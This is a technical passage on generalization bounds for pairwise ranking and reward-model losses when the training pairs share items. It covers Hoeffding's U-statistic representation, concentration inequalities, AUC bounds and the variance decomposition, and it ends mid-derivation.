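# Generalization bounds for pairwise losses when the training pairs are dependent

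## Pairwise losses and why the training pairs are dependent

A pairwise loss measures a model's error on two examples at once. Most losses in machine learning use one example, such as a message that a spam filter labels correctly or incorrectly. In ranking, however, a document's score of 0.7 can only be judged against another document's score. Similar problems arise in search, credit scoring and face recognition, and in training reward models, which score a language model's responses to a prompt and usually learn from human or AI judgements of which of two responses is better.

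A generalization bound limits, with high probability, how far the error on new pairs can exceed the error on the training pairs. Textbook bounds assume that the terms in the training average are independent. Pairs usually break that assumption because the same document or response appears in many of them.

### The losses

Each document in a collection has features $x$ and a relevance label $y$. A scoring function $s$ assigns a number to every document, and training pushes it to give the more relevant of any two the higher number. We call each independently drawn example $z=(x,y)$ an item, and two items together with a label saying which is better a comparison, or pair. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2006) pointed out in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that this makes ranking a binary classification problem on pairs, where the task is to predict which of two items has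 the larger label.

The plainest loss counts wrong guesses. In the form that Agarwal and Niyogi (2009), in *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability*, use, a tie in the scores costs one half, as if a coin broke it:

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}(s;z,z') = \mathbb{1}[(y-y')(s(x)-s(x'))<0] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s(x)=s(x')].$$

They also study a version multiplied by $|y-y'|$, so the loss for misordering labels 0 and 5 is five times the loss for misordering 0 and 1.

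The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets nothing from it. Practitioners replace it with a convex function of the margin $t$, the amount by which the better item outscores the worse one (negative when the order is wrong). The two common choices are

$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\,1-t), \qquad \text{logistic: } \log_2(1+e^{-t}).$$

The hinge and logistic losses are always at least as large as the 0-1 loss. If the better document scores 0.5 higher than the worse one, the 0-1 loss is 0, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the logistic loss is 0.68. If it scores 0.5 lower, the losses are 1, 1.5 and 1.41.

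Reward models mostly use the logistic loss under another name. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, gives each response $a$ to a prompt $q$ a scalar reward $r(q,a)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a)-r(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Fitting it by maximum likelihood means minimizing, for a preferred response $a$ and a rejected response $b$,

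$$\ell_{\mathrm{BT}}(r;q,a,b) = -\ln \sigma\big(r(q,a)-r(q,b)\big) = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(r(q,a)-r(q,b))}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss with the natural logarithm in place of base 2. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that ranking researchers often use it without mentioning the model behind it, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling. A reward gap of 1 in favour of the preferred response corresponds to a preference probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, while a gap of 1 in favour of the other response gives a loss of 1.31. The loss has no upper limit, but the inequalities below need bounded terms. If rewards stay within $[-C,C]$, the loss is at most $\ln(1+e^{2C})$, which is about 10 when $C=5$.

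### Risks, gaps and the average over all pairs

The population risk of a scoring function is its expected loss on fresh data, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the $N$ training comparisons:

$$R(s)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(s;Z,Z'), \qquad \hat R(s)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell_k(s).$$

Let $\hat s$ be the function that training returns. Its generalization gap is $R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)$. Its excess risk is $R(\hat s)-\inf_{s} R(s)$, where the infimum is over either the class $\mathcal S$ that the training procedure searches or all functions. These two choices can give quite different values, and if $\mathcal S$ is a poor class, a model can have small excess risk relative to it and still be poor.

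For 0-1 loss and binary labels, the population risk $R(s)$ can be converted to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a relevant item outscores an irrelevant one. Clémençon and colleagues define the loss as zero for two items with the same label, so if a fraction $p$ of items is relevant, the AUC equals $1-R(s)/(2p(1-p))$. With $p=0.1$, a risk of 0.018 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.9.

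A model trained on a convex loss still has to do well on the 0-1 loss. Clémençon and colleagues carry over a result from classification that bounds the excess 0-1 risk by a constant times the excess hinge risk, or by a constant times the square root of the excess logistic risk, where each excess is measured against the lowest risk any function can achieve. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the excess fraction of misordered pairs is at most of order 0.1.

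Suppose $\hat s$ minimizes the empirical risk over $\mathcal S$, and let $s^\circ$ be the function in $\mathcal S$ with the lowest population risk. Then

$$R(\hat s)-R(s^\circ) = [R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)] + [\hat R(\hat s)-\hat R(s^\circ)] + [\hat R(s^\circ)-R(s^\circ)].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, so the excess risk within the class is at most $2\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}|\hat R(s)-R(s)|$. It is therefore enough to bound how far an empirical average can be from its expectation, first for one function and then for all functions in the class at once.

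When the training set contains every pair from $n$ items, the empirical average has a name. A U-statistic, a notion that goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, is the average of a symmetric function $h$, here called the pair function, over all pairs in a sample:

$$U_n(h)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}h(Z_i,Z_j).$$

The U-statistic is the ordinary sample variance when $h(x,x')=(x-x')^2/2$, and the empirical risk when $h$ is a pairwise loss. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, list ranking, clustering and metric learning (learning a distance under which items with the same label lie close together) among the tasks that take this form. The reason to use all pairs is that the U-statistic has the smallest variance among unbiased estimates of the population risk from $n$ items. But the averaged terms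 are then dependent, which Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026), in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, call the "main difficulty" of the analysis.

### Where the usual argument needs independence

Fix one scoring function before looking at any data, and let its losses on the $N$ comparisons lie between 0 and 1. If those losses are independent, Hoeffding's inequality says

$$P\big(R(s)-\hat R(s)\ge t\big)\le e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

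The proof is short enough to show where the assumption enters. Put $D_k=R(s)-\ell_k$. For any $\lambda>0$, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of the sum gives

$$P\Big(\sum_k D_k\ge Nt\Big)\le e^{-\lambda Nt}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sum_k D_k}=e^{-\lambda Nt}\prod_k \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda D_k}\le e^{-\lambda Nt+N\lambda^2/8},$$

and $\lambda=4t$ yields the result. Only the equality in the middle, which turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, uses independence. An extreme case shows how badly it can fail. Let the loss be 0 or 1 with equal chance and copy a single comparison 100 times. At $\lambda=0.1$ the product on the right is about 1.13, while the true expectation is about 74.

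Training on overlapping pairs is a milder form of training on 100 copies of one comparison. Five items, A to E, form 10 pairs. The pair AB shares an item with the six pairs AC, AD, AE, BC, BD and BE, and is disjoint from CD, CE and DE. The same counts hold for every pair, so of the 45 ways to pick two pairs, $10\times6/2=30$ overlap and 15 do not. Suppose the five labels are 1 to 5 and the scoring function orders everything correctly except that it puts the best item last. That one bad score misorders all four pairs containing the item, so the empirical risk is $4/10=0.4$.

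Sharing an item can also make two pairs' labels dependent. If the labels put A, B and C in a random order, A beats each of the others with probability 1/2 but beats both with probability 1/3, where independence would give 1/4. Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, treat two pairs as independent exactly when they have no item in common. Disjoint pairs are always independent. Pairs that share an item can be independent too, but in practice they nearly always have some dependence. A proof in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), on ranking candidate designs from logged data, begins with the same obstacle.

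Dependence between pairs still matters when $n$ is large, even though a smaller fraction of the pairs overlap. Each pair shares an item with $2(n-2)$ of the other $n(n-1)/2-1$ pairs, which for $n=1000$ is 1,996 out of 499,499, or 0.4%. But the 499,500 pairs are built from only 1,000 independent items, and they act like about $n/2$ independent pairs. If we put $N=499{,}500$ into Hoeffding's inequality, we would conclude with 95% confidence that the empirical risk of a fixed function understates its population risk by less than about 0.0017, which is false in general.

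### Three ways the comparisons arise

How much of this matters depends on how the data came about, and published theorems do not all assume the same thing.

In the setting described so far, the training pairs are all $N=n(n-1)/2$ pairs of $n$ independent items. Clémençon and colleagues use this setting, as do Agarwal and Niyogi. Disjoint pairs are independent, but overlapping pairs generally are not.

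Alternatively, the comparisons may be independent draws. In his lecture slides *Ranking*, Mohri notes that a distribution over points gives a quadratic number of examples and a "dependency issue", whereas a distribution over pairs gives only as many examples as there are labelled pairs, which are assumed independent. The two items within a comparison may be related in any way, as long as the comparisons are independent of each other. Standard bounds then apply with the full $N$. Much theory about preference data makes this assumption. For example, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) assumes independent triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and notes that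 these often fail in practice. Even if the judges' choices are independent given the responses, two comparisons that contain the same randomly generated response can be dependent, because both losses depend on that response.

Grouped data are the case closest to reward modelling as laboratories have practised it. There are $m$ independent prompts and $K$ responses drawn given each prompt, which makes $N=mK(K-1)/2$ comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on labellers' rankings of 4 to 9 responses at a time. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, which they found to be very correlated. Web search data have the same structure, with queries in place of prompts and documents in place of responses. *Generalization error bounds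 for learning to rank* (2016) examines whether a bound for this setting must get worse as the document lists get longer. In grouped data, unlike in all pairs of independent items, two comparisons that involve four different responses can still be dependent, because they share a prompt. With five responses to a prompt, all 45 couples of comparisons may therefore be dependent, compared with 30 for five independent items.

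### McDiarmid's inequality, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Hoeffding's inequality covers sums and averages. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality covers any function $f$ of independent variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ that no single variable can move very far. If replacing $Z_i$ alone changes $f$ by at most $c_i$, then, in the form that Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, give,

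$$P\big(f-\mathbb{E}f\ge t\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

For an average of $N$ independent losses, $c_i=1/N$ and the bounded differences inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. It also applies to pairs, because we can take the variables to be the items, which are independent even though the pairs are not. Replacing one item changes $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so it changes the average by at most $2/n$. The sum of the $c_i^2$ is then $4/n$, and the probability is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. For 1000 items and 95% confidence, this allows a deviation of 0.077, about 45 times the figure from treating the pairs as independent. Regrouping the pairs gives a somewhat smaller deviation. The inequality also applies when $f$ is the largest deviation over a whole class, which is not a sum.

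That extension is necessary, because $\hat s$ depends on the data, and a bound for a function fixed in advance does not apply to it. One has to control every function in the class at once, and so to measure how rich the class is. The VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, does this for functions with two values:

$$V=\max\{k:\ \text{some } k \text{ points can receive all } 2^k \text{ labelings from the class}\}.$$

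In pairwise problems, each point is a pair of items, and its label indicates which item comes first. A linear score $s(x)=w\cdot x$ with $d$ features orders a pair by the sign of $w\cdot(x-x')$, so its VC dimension is at most $d$. No scoring function can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so, ties aside, a set of pairs that contains a cycle cannot receive all labelings. Among five items, the largest set without a cycle has four pairs. Five items can be ordered in $5!=120$ ways, so even an arbitrarily flexible scoring function can produce at most 120 of the $2^{10}=1024$ conceivable labelings of the 10 pairs.

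Rademacher complexity measures richness on the data distribution at hand, and it also works for real-valued functions. Draw random signs $\varepsilon_k=\pm1$, independent and equally likely, and ask how well the best function in a class $\mathcal F$ can match them on $N$ points:

$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\varepsilon_k f(W_k).$$

For functions with values in $[0,1]$ it runs from 0, for a class with a single function, to 1/2, for a class that can fit any pattern. A class of VC dimension $V$ has complexity at most a constant times $\sqrt{V/N}$. Some papers fold a factor of 2 into the definition, which is worth checking before comparing constants. For $N$ independent points, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ with values in $[0,1]$ satisfies

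$$\mathbb{E}f\le\frac1N\sum_k f(W_k)+2\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Mohri gives the version for independently drawn comparisons. The training error is a margin loss, equal to 1 on misordered pairs, 0 once the margin reaches a chosen $\rho$, and linear in between. The complexity term becomes $2/\rho$ times the sum of two complexities of the scoring functions, one for the first items of the pairs and one for the second. For linear scores with weight vectors and features of length at most 1, $N=10{,}000$ independent comparisons and $\rho=0.5$, each complexity is at most $1/\sqrt N=0.01$, so the complexity term is at most 0.08. The confidence term is 0.012 at 95%, so the misordering rate on new pairs exceeds the training margin loss by at most about 0.092.

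The proof of such a bound uses independence twice. The first use is in McDiarmid's inequality, which shows that the largest deviation over the class stays near its mean. As above, one can apply the inequality to items instead of pairs. The second use is in symmetrization, which is harder to adapt. This step replaces the population risk with the average over a second, hypothetical sample, then puts a random sign in front of each difference between the two samples. Flipping a sign amounts to exchanging one training comparison with its hypothetical counterpart, so the step requires that such an exchange leave the joint distribution unchanged. If AB and AC are both in the training set, exchanging AB alone replaces A in one comparison but not in the other, which changes the joint distribution. Usunier and colleagues remark that symmetrization works only within a sum whose terms are independent.

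## Regrouping all pairs into independent ones

Hoeffding's inequality and symmetrization both require a sum of independent terms, but the terms in an average over all pairs of $n$ items are dependent. In 1963, Hoeffding rewrote this average as an average of many smaller averages, each of which uses no item more than once. The terms within each smaller average are independent, so bounds for independent data carry over, with $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ ($n/2$ rounded down) as the sample size instead of the number of pairs.

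### Hoeffding's representation

Four items A, B, C and D form six pairs. There are three ways to split the items into two disjoint pairs: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Each of the six pairs occurs in exactly one of these matchings, so

$$\frac{h_{AB}+h_{AC}+h_{AD}+h_{BC}+h_{BD}+h_{CD}}{6}=\frac13\left[\frac{h_{AB}+h_{CD}}{2}+\frac{h_{AC}+h_{BD}}{2}+\frac{h_{AD}+h_{BC}}{2}\right].$$

Suppose items A, B, C and D have labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a scoring function swaps A with B and C with D but orders the other four pairs correctly. The three matchings have average losses of 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1/3, the same as the share of misordered pairs (2 out of 6). The two losses in a matching are independent because their pairs have no item in common. The matchings depend on each other because all three contain the same four items.

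For general $n$, put the items in some order $\pi$ and pair the first item with the one $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ places later, the second with the next, and so on. Every pair turns up equally often over the $n!$ orderings, which gives Hoeffding's representation:

$$U_n(h)=\frac1{n!}\sum_\pi V_\pi,\qquad V_\pi=\frac1{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}h\big(Z_{\pi(i)},Z_{\pi(\lfloor n/2\rfloor+i)}\big).$$

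With four items, each matching comes from 8 of the 24 orderings. With an odd number of items, each ordering leaves one out, but every pair still gets equal weight because different orderings leave out different items. The identity is useful in proofs, but its right-hand side is impractical to compute because 1,000 items have about $10^{1283}$ matchings.

### From one matching to all pairs

Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Fix a scoring function $s$ with losses in $[0,1]$, and apply Jensen's inequality to the exponential:

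$$e^{\lambda(R(s)-\hat R(s))}\le\frac1{n!}\sum_\pi e^{\lambda(R(s)-V_\pi)}.$$

Now take expectations. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations however strongly the terms depend on each other, and every $V_\pi$ has the same distribution. The right-hand side therefore has the same expectation as a single matching, for which the product step in Hoeffding's proof is legitimate:

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(R(s)-\hat R(s))}\le \mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(R(s)-V_\pi)}\le e^{\lambda^2/(8\lfloor n/2\rfloor)}.$$

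Markov's inequality with $\lambda=4\lfloor n/2\rfloor t$ finishes the proof as before. The same steps extend any bound proved through the expected exponential from independent pairs to all pairs. We cannot transfer a tail bound directly, because averaging can increase a tail probability. For example, the score of a fair coin, 0 or 1, is at least 1/2 with probability 1/2, but the average score of two independent coins is at least 1/2 with probability 3/4.

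Counting deviations in both directions, the result is

$$P\big(|\hat R(s)-R(s)|> t\big)\le 2e^{-2\lfloor n/2\rfloor t^2}\le 2e^{-(n-1)t^2}.$$

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the two-sided margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40/999}\approx 0.061$. The one-sided margin, which guards only against underestimating the risk, is 0.055, compared with 0.077 from McDiarmid's inequality. Treating all 499,500 pairs as independent would shrink the two-sided margin to about 0.0019.

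An example shows why 0.0019 is wrong. Suppose each item is independently hard with probability 1/2, and a pair's loss is half the number of hard items in it. Every item appears in $n-1$ pairs, so the average loss over all pairs equals the fraction of hard items in the sample. With 1,000 items, that fraction has a standard deviation of 0.016 and falls within 0.0019 of its expected value, 0.5, in only about 8% of samples.

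For losses in a wider range $[a,b]$, the exponent is divided by $(b-a)^2$, as Nguyen (2019) recalls in *Concentration-based confidence intervals for U-statistics*. The Bradley-Terry loss with rewards in $[-5,5]$ has a range of 10, so the margin for 1,000 items grows from 0.061 to 0.61. A loss on three items would leave $\lfloor n/3\rfloor$ independent groups. In *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, Janson (2002) proved the same inequality for independent items that need not be identically distributed, with a different function allowed for each pair, and connected the count $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ to colouring a graph of overlapping pairs.

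Hoeffding also gave a version for losses with a small variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P\big(|\hat R(s)-R(s)|>t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lfloor n/2\rfloor t^2}{2\sigma^2+2t/3}\Big).$$

A scoring function that misorders 2% of pairs has $\sigma^2=0.02\times0.98$, and the margin for 1,000 items falls from 0.061 to 0.020. Since $\sigma^2$ is usually unknown, Nguyen derives confidence intervals that replace it with an estimate from the sample.

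### Bounds for a learned scoring function

Clémençon and colleagues carry the regrouping over to a whole class of scoring functions in a short lemma, their Lemma 14. Write $V(s)$ for the average loss of $s$ on one fixed matching of $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ disjoint pairs. In the form needed here, the lemma gives, for every convex nondecreasing function $\psi$,

$$\mathbb E\,\psi\Big(\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}|\hat R(s)-R(s)|\Big)\le\mathbb E\,\psi\Big(\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}|V(s)-R(s)|\Big).$$

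Besides Jensen's inequality, the proof only needs the fact that the largest deviation of the average over matchings is at most the average of each matching's largest deviation. This holds because the first quantity uses a single function $s$ for all matchings, whereas the second lets each matching have its own worst function.

Symmetrization is now safe. The pairs in $V(s)$ are disjoint, so exchanging one of them with a hypothetical counterpart replaces two items that occur nowhere else in the sum. With random signs $\varepsilon_i$, define

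$$A_n=\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}\frac1{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}\varepsilon_i\,\ell(s;Z_i,Z_{\lfloor n/2\rfloor+i})\Big|.$$

Its expectation is the Rademacher complexity of the pair losses on $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ independent pairs, apart from the absolute value. Proposition 2 of the paper states that if $\hat s$ minimizes the 0-1 loss over all pairs, then

$$\mathbb E\,\psi\Big(R(\hat s)-\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}R(s)\Big)\le\mathbb E\,\psi(4A_n).$$

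The 4 is a product of two factors of 2. The excess risk is at most twice the largest deviation, and symmetrization costs another factor of 2. Taking $\psi$ to be an exponential and applying McDiarmid's and Markov's inequalities gives Corollary 3, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(\hat s)-\inf_{s\in\mathcal S}R(s)\le 4\,\mathbb E A_n+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the largest deviation, before introducing the random signs, improves the second 4 to a 2. The same argument bounds the generalization gap by half of this improved bound, $2\,\mathbb E A_n+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)}$.

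If the class has VC dimension $V$, then $\mathbb E A_n\le c\sqrt{V/n}$ for a universal constant $c$. This is the usual rate for classification, but here $n$ is the number of items, not the number of pairs. When the training set consists of all pairs, reducing the bound by a factor of 10 requires 100 times as many items, and so about 10,000 times as many pairs.

To put numbers on it without knowing $c$, one can count loss patterns. A class of VC dimension $V$ produces at most $(en/2V)^V$ different patterns of 0-1 losses on $n/2$ pairs, which leads to

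$$\mathbb E A_n\le2\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2(en/2V)^V\big)}{n}}.$$

This is slightly weaker than $c\sqrt{V/n}$, by a logarithm. For linear scores with 10 features, $V$ is at most 10. At 95% confidence, Corollary 3 limits the excess risk to about 0.27 with 100,000 items and about 0.094 with a million. With 1,000 items the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, even though the margin for one fixed function was only 0.061.

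### Convex losses

Clémençon and colleagues repeat the argument for convex losses such as the hinge and the logistic. Let $f(x,x')$ be a real-valued function that ranks $x$ above $x'$ when it is positive, such as a difference of scores, and let every $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ take values in $[-M,M]$. The loss is $\varphi(-t)$, where $t$ is the margin and $\varphi$ is convex and increasing. Let $A(f)$ be the expected loss, $\hat f$ the minimizer of the average loss over all pairs, and $\mathfrak R_{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}(\mathcal F)$ the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ disjoint pairs. Proposition 12 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

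$$A(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}A(f)\le 8M\varphi'(M)\,\mathfrak R_{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{2M^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The slope $\varphi'(M)$ enters through a contraction inequality, under which passing functions through a loss of slope at most $L$ multiplies their Rademacher complexity by at most $L$. Contraction requires only the slope, so the extra $M$ in the first term of the preprint's formula is unnecessary. The second term lacks the factor of 2 that converts a deviation into an excess risk. It also assumes that the loss varies by no more than about $1.4M$ over $[-M,M]$, but the exponential loss $\varphi(x)=e^x$ varies by far more.

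For the Bradley-Terry loss, the steps are easy to redo. Its slope is below 1 and it varies by exactly $M$ over $[-M,M]$, so the generalization gap is at most

$$2\,\mathfrak R_{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}(\mathcal F)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\lfloor n/2\rfloor}}.$$

If scores are linear, with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, then score differences lie in $[-2,2]$ and $M=2$. For 10,000 items, the complexity is at most $2/\sqrt{5000}\approx0.028$, and the gap is at most $0.057+0.035\approx0.091$ with 95% confidence. Treating the 50 million pairs as independent would give a bound of 0.0009.

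Proposition 12 also limits how fast a model class may grow with the data. Clémençon and colleagues show that, for a class built by weighted voting among simple rules, the ranking risk converges to the lowest possible value if $M$ goes to infinity while $M^2\varphi'(M)/\sqrt n$ goes to zero. The simple rules must have finite VC dimension, and their weighted votes must be able to approximate any ranking function well enough. With a hinge or logistic loss, $M$ may grow at any rate slower than $n^{1/4}$, but with the exponential loss it must stay below about $\tfrac12\ln n$.

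### The area under the ROC curve

When labels are binary, only pairs of one positive and one negative item matter, and there may be far more items of one kind than the other. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) had bounded the AUC for this case without regrouping pairs. It fixes the labels, with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, and treats the empirical AUC, the fraction of the $n_+n_-$ positive-negative pairs in the right order, as a function of independent items.

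Replacing one positive changes the orders of $n_-$ pairs out of $n_+n_-$, so it moves the empirical AUC by at most $1/n_+$. Replacing one negative moves it by at most $1/n_-$. The squared changes add up to $1/n_++1/n_-$, and McDiarmid's inequality gives, for a fixed scoring function,

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}-\mathrm{AUC}|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n_+n_-t^2}{n_++n_-}\Big).$$

Comparing this bound with Hoeffding's inequality gives an effective number of comparisons of $n_+n_-/(n_++n_-)$. This number lies between half the size of the smaller group and its full size, so when positives are scarce, adding negatives cannot raise it above the number of positives.

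| Positives | Negatives | Positive-negative pairs | Effective number in the bound | Margin at 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 250 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 900 | 90,000 | 90 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.9 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 990 | 9,900 | 9.9 | 0.432 |

Going from 900 negatives to 100,000 multiplies the number of pairs by 111 and takes the margin only from 0.143 to 0.136.

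Regrouping gives a somewhat smaller margin for the AUC. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) uses Hoeffding's representation for several independent samples, such as positives and negatives. Matching each item of the smaller group with a different item of the larger one yields $\min(n_+,n_-)$ disjoint pairs. The margin drops from 0.086 to 0.061 with 500 of each, but only from 0.143 to 0.136 with 100 positives and 900 negatives. Bounding the AUC directly still gives a much smaller margin than converting a bound on the ranking risk over all pairs. If 10% of items are positive, the conversion divides the margin by 0.18, so a margin of 0.061 for 1,000 items becomes 0.34.

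These figures are worst cases over data distributions. For a scoring function whose true AUC is $a$, Agarwal and colleagues note that the variance of the empirical AUC can be as large as $a(1-a)/\min(n_+,n_-)$ and as small as $a(1-a)/(n_+n_-)$, the variance for $n_+n_-$ independent pairs. With 500 positives, 500 negatives and $a=0.9$, the standard deviation is between 0.0006 and 0.013. Estimating the standard deviation from the sample can give tighter confidence intervals, but their coverage is only approximate.

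For a learned scoring function, Agarwal and colleagues measure the richness of the class $\mathcal S$ with the bipartite rank-shatter coefficient $r(\mathcal S,n_+,n_-)$. Each function in $\mathcal S$ produces a matrix with one row per positive and one column per negative, where an entry is 1 if the positive scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and 1/2 for a tie. The coefficient is the largest number of different matrices that functions in $\mathcal S$ can produce on any $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives. With two positives and two negatives, only 51 of the $3^4=81$ conceivable matrices can occur, because all four comparisons must be consistent with a single set of scores.

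Their proof symmetrizes by exchanging items. Every item gets a hypothetical counterpart with the same label, and a coin flip decides whether to exchange the two. Exchanging a positive replaces a whole row of the matrix at once, so the joint distribution stays the same. McDiarmid's inequality applied to the coin flips, together with a count of the possible matrices, gives

$$P\Big(\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}|\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}(s)-\mathrm{AUC}(s)|\ge t\Big)\le4\,r(\mathcal S,2n_+,2n_-)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n_+n_-t^2}{8(n_++n_-)}\Big).$$

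The exponent is 16 times smaller than for a fixed function because two effects each reduce it by a factor of 4. Symmetrization halves the deviation to be ruled out, and each coin flip can change the difference between the two samples' AUCs by twice as much as replacing an item can change one AUC.

The bound is useful only if the coefficient grows more slowly than the exponential shrinks. For unrestricted scoring functions, the coefficient is at least $3^{\max(n_+,n_-)}$, so the bound is vacuous. For linear scores on $d$ features, it is at most $(2en_+n_-/d)^d$, which is polynomial in the sample size. For linear scores on a single feature, it is 3 at any sample size, because the function can only rank items in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, or tie them all. With 500 positives, 500 negatives and 95% confidence, the margin for a single feature is 0.42, compared with 0.66 from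 an earlier bound by Freund and co-workers, who developed the ranking algorithm RankBoost.

Agarwal and colleagues concede that their bound is generally too loose for quantitative predictions. They trained linear scoring functions with RankBoost on synthetic data with 16 features and up to about 600 items, and measured test AUCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.9. For 250 positives and 250 negatives, the bound with the polynomial estimate of $r$ allows the true AUC to be 3.5 below the training AUC, though AUC only ranges from 0 to 1. They argue that the bound is still useful for analysis because its curve has the same shape as the test AUC as the sample grows. This is weak support, since almost any guarantee that tightens like $1/\sqrt n$ would rise and flatten in much the same way.

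### The same guarantee from n/2 pairs

Clémençon and colleagues point out a limitation of their first-order bounds, which all also hold for a procedure that pairs item 1 with item $\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1$, item 2 with item $\lfloor n/2\rfloor+2$, and so on, and minimizes the loss on those pairs alone. With 1,000 items, this procedure has the same guarantee even though it discards 499,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

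The reason is that the right-hand side of Lemma 14 is the deviation for a single matching, and every later step bounds that quantity. The lemma shows that averaging over all pairs is never worse than using one matching, as measured by a convex nondecreasing function of the largest deviation, but it doesn't quantify any improvement.

For some losses, no improvement is possible. In the example with hard and easy items, every matching of 1,000 items contains each item once, so its average loss is the fraction of hard items, the same as the average over all pairs. Clémençon and colleagues call their result "in a certain sense, not improvable". For most losses, however, the average over all pairs has a lower variance than the average over one matching, and an argument that uses only the range of the loss, or the variance of a single pair, cannot account for the difference. Janson observes the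 same weakness in the method generally. It uses only the independence within large groups of terms, so it treats two comparisons that share an item as fully dependent even when their losses are almost uncorrelated.

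## Separating single-item effects from pair effects to get faster rates

The average loss over all pairs varies from one sample to the next because some items are hard to rank against almost any partner, and some pairs are hard only in combination. Pair effects fade much faster than item effects because they average out over $n(n-1)/2$ pairs rather than $n$ items. Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition separates the two effects, gives the exact variance of a U-statistic, and explains when training on all pairs beats training on one matching.

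### The Hoeffding decomposition

Let $\theta=\mathbb E\,h(Z,Z')$ be the mean of the pair function, and define

$$h_1(z)=\mathbb E\,h(z,Z')-\theta,\qquad g(z,z')=h(z,z')-\theta-h_1(z)-h_1(z').$$

If $h$ is a loss, $h_1(z)$ is the amount by which item $z$'s average loss against random partners exceeds the overall average. The function $g$ is whatever the two item effects leave unexplained. Now average $h=\theta+h_1(z)+h_1(z')+g$ over all pairs. Each item belongs to $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so its effect gets weight $2/n$, and

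$$U_n-\theta=2T_n+W_n,\qquad T_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_1(Z_i),\qquad W_n=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}g(Z_i,Z_j).$$

$T_n$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero. The terms of $W_n$ still share items, but $g$ averages to zero over one item when the other is fixed. Statisticians call a pair function, and the U-statistic built from it, degenerate when the function's average over a random partner is the same for every item, so $W_n$ is degenerate.

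Degeneracy makes the values of $g$ on overlapping pairs uncorrelated. Given item A, the values $g(A,B)$ and $g(A,C)$ are independent and each has mean zero, so their product has mean zero too. $W_n$ therefore has the same variance as an average of $n(n-1)/2$ independent terms, even though its terms are not independent.

### The variance of an average over all pairs

Write $\zeta_1$ for the variance of $h_1(Z)$ and $\zeta_2$ for the variance of $h(Z,Z')$. Two pairs with one item in common have covariance $\zeta_1$, and disjoint pairs have covariance zero. Each pair overlaps with $2(n-2)$ others, so

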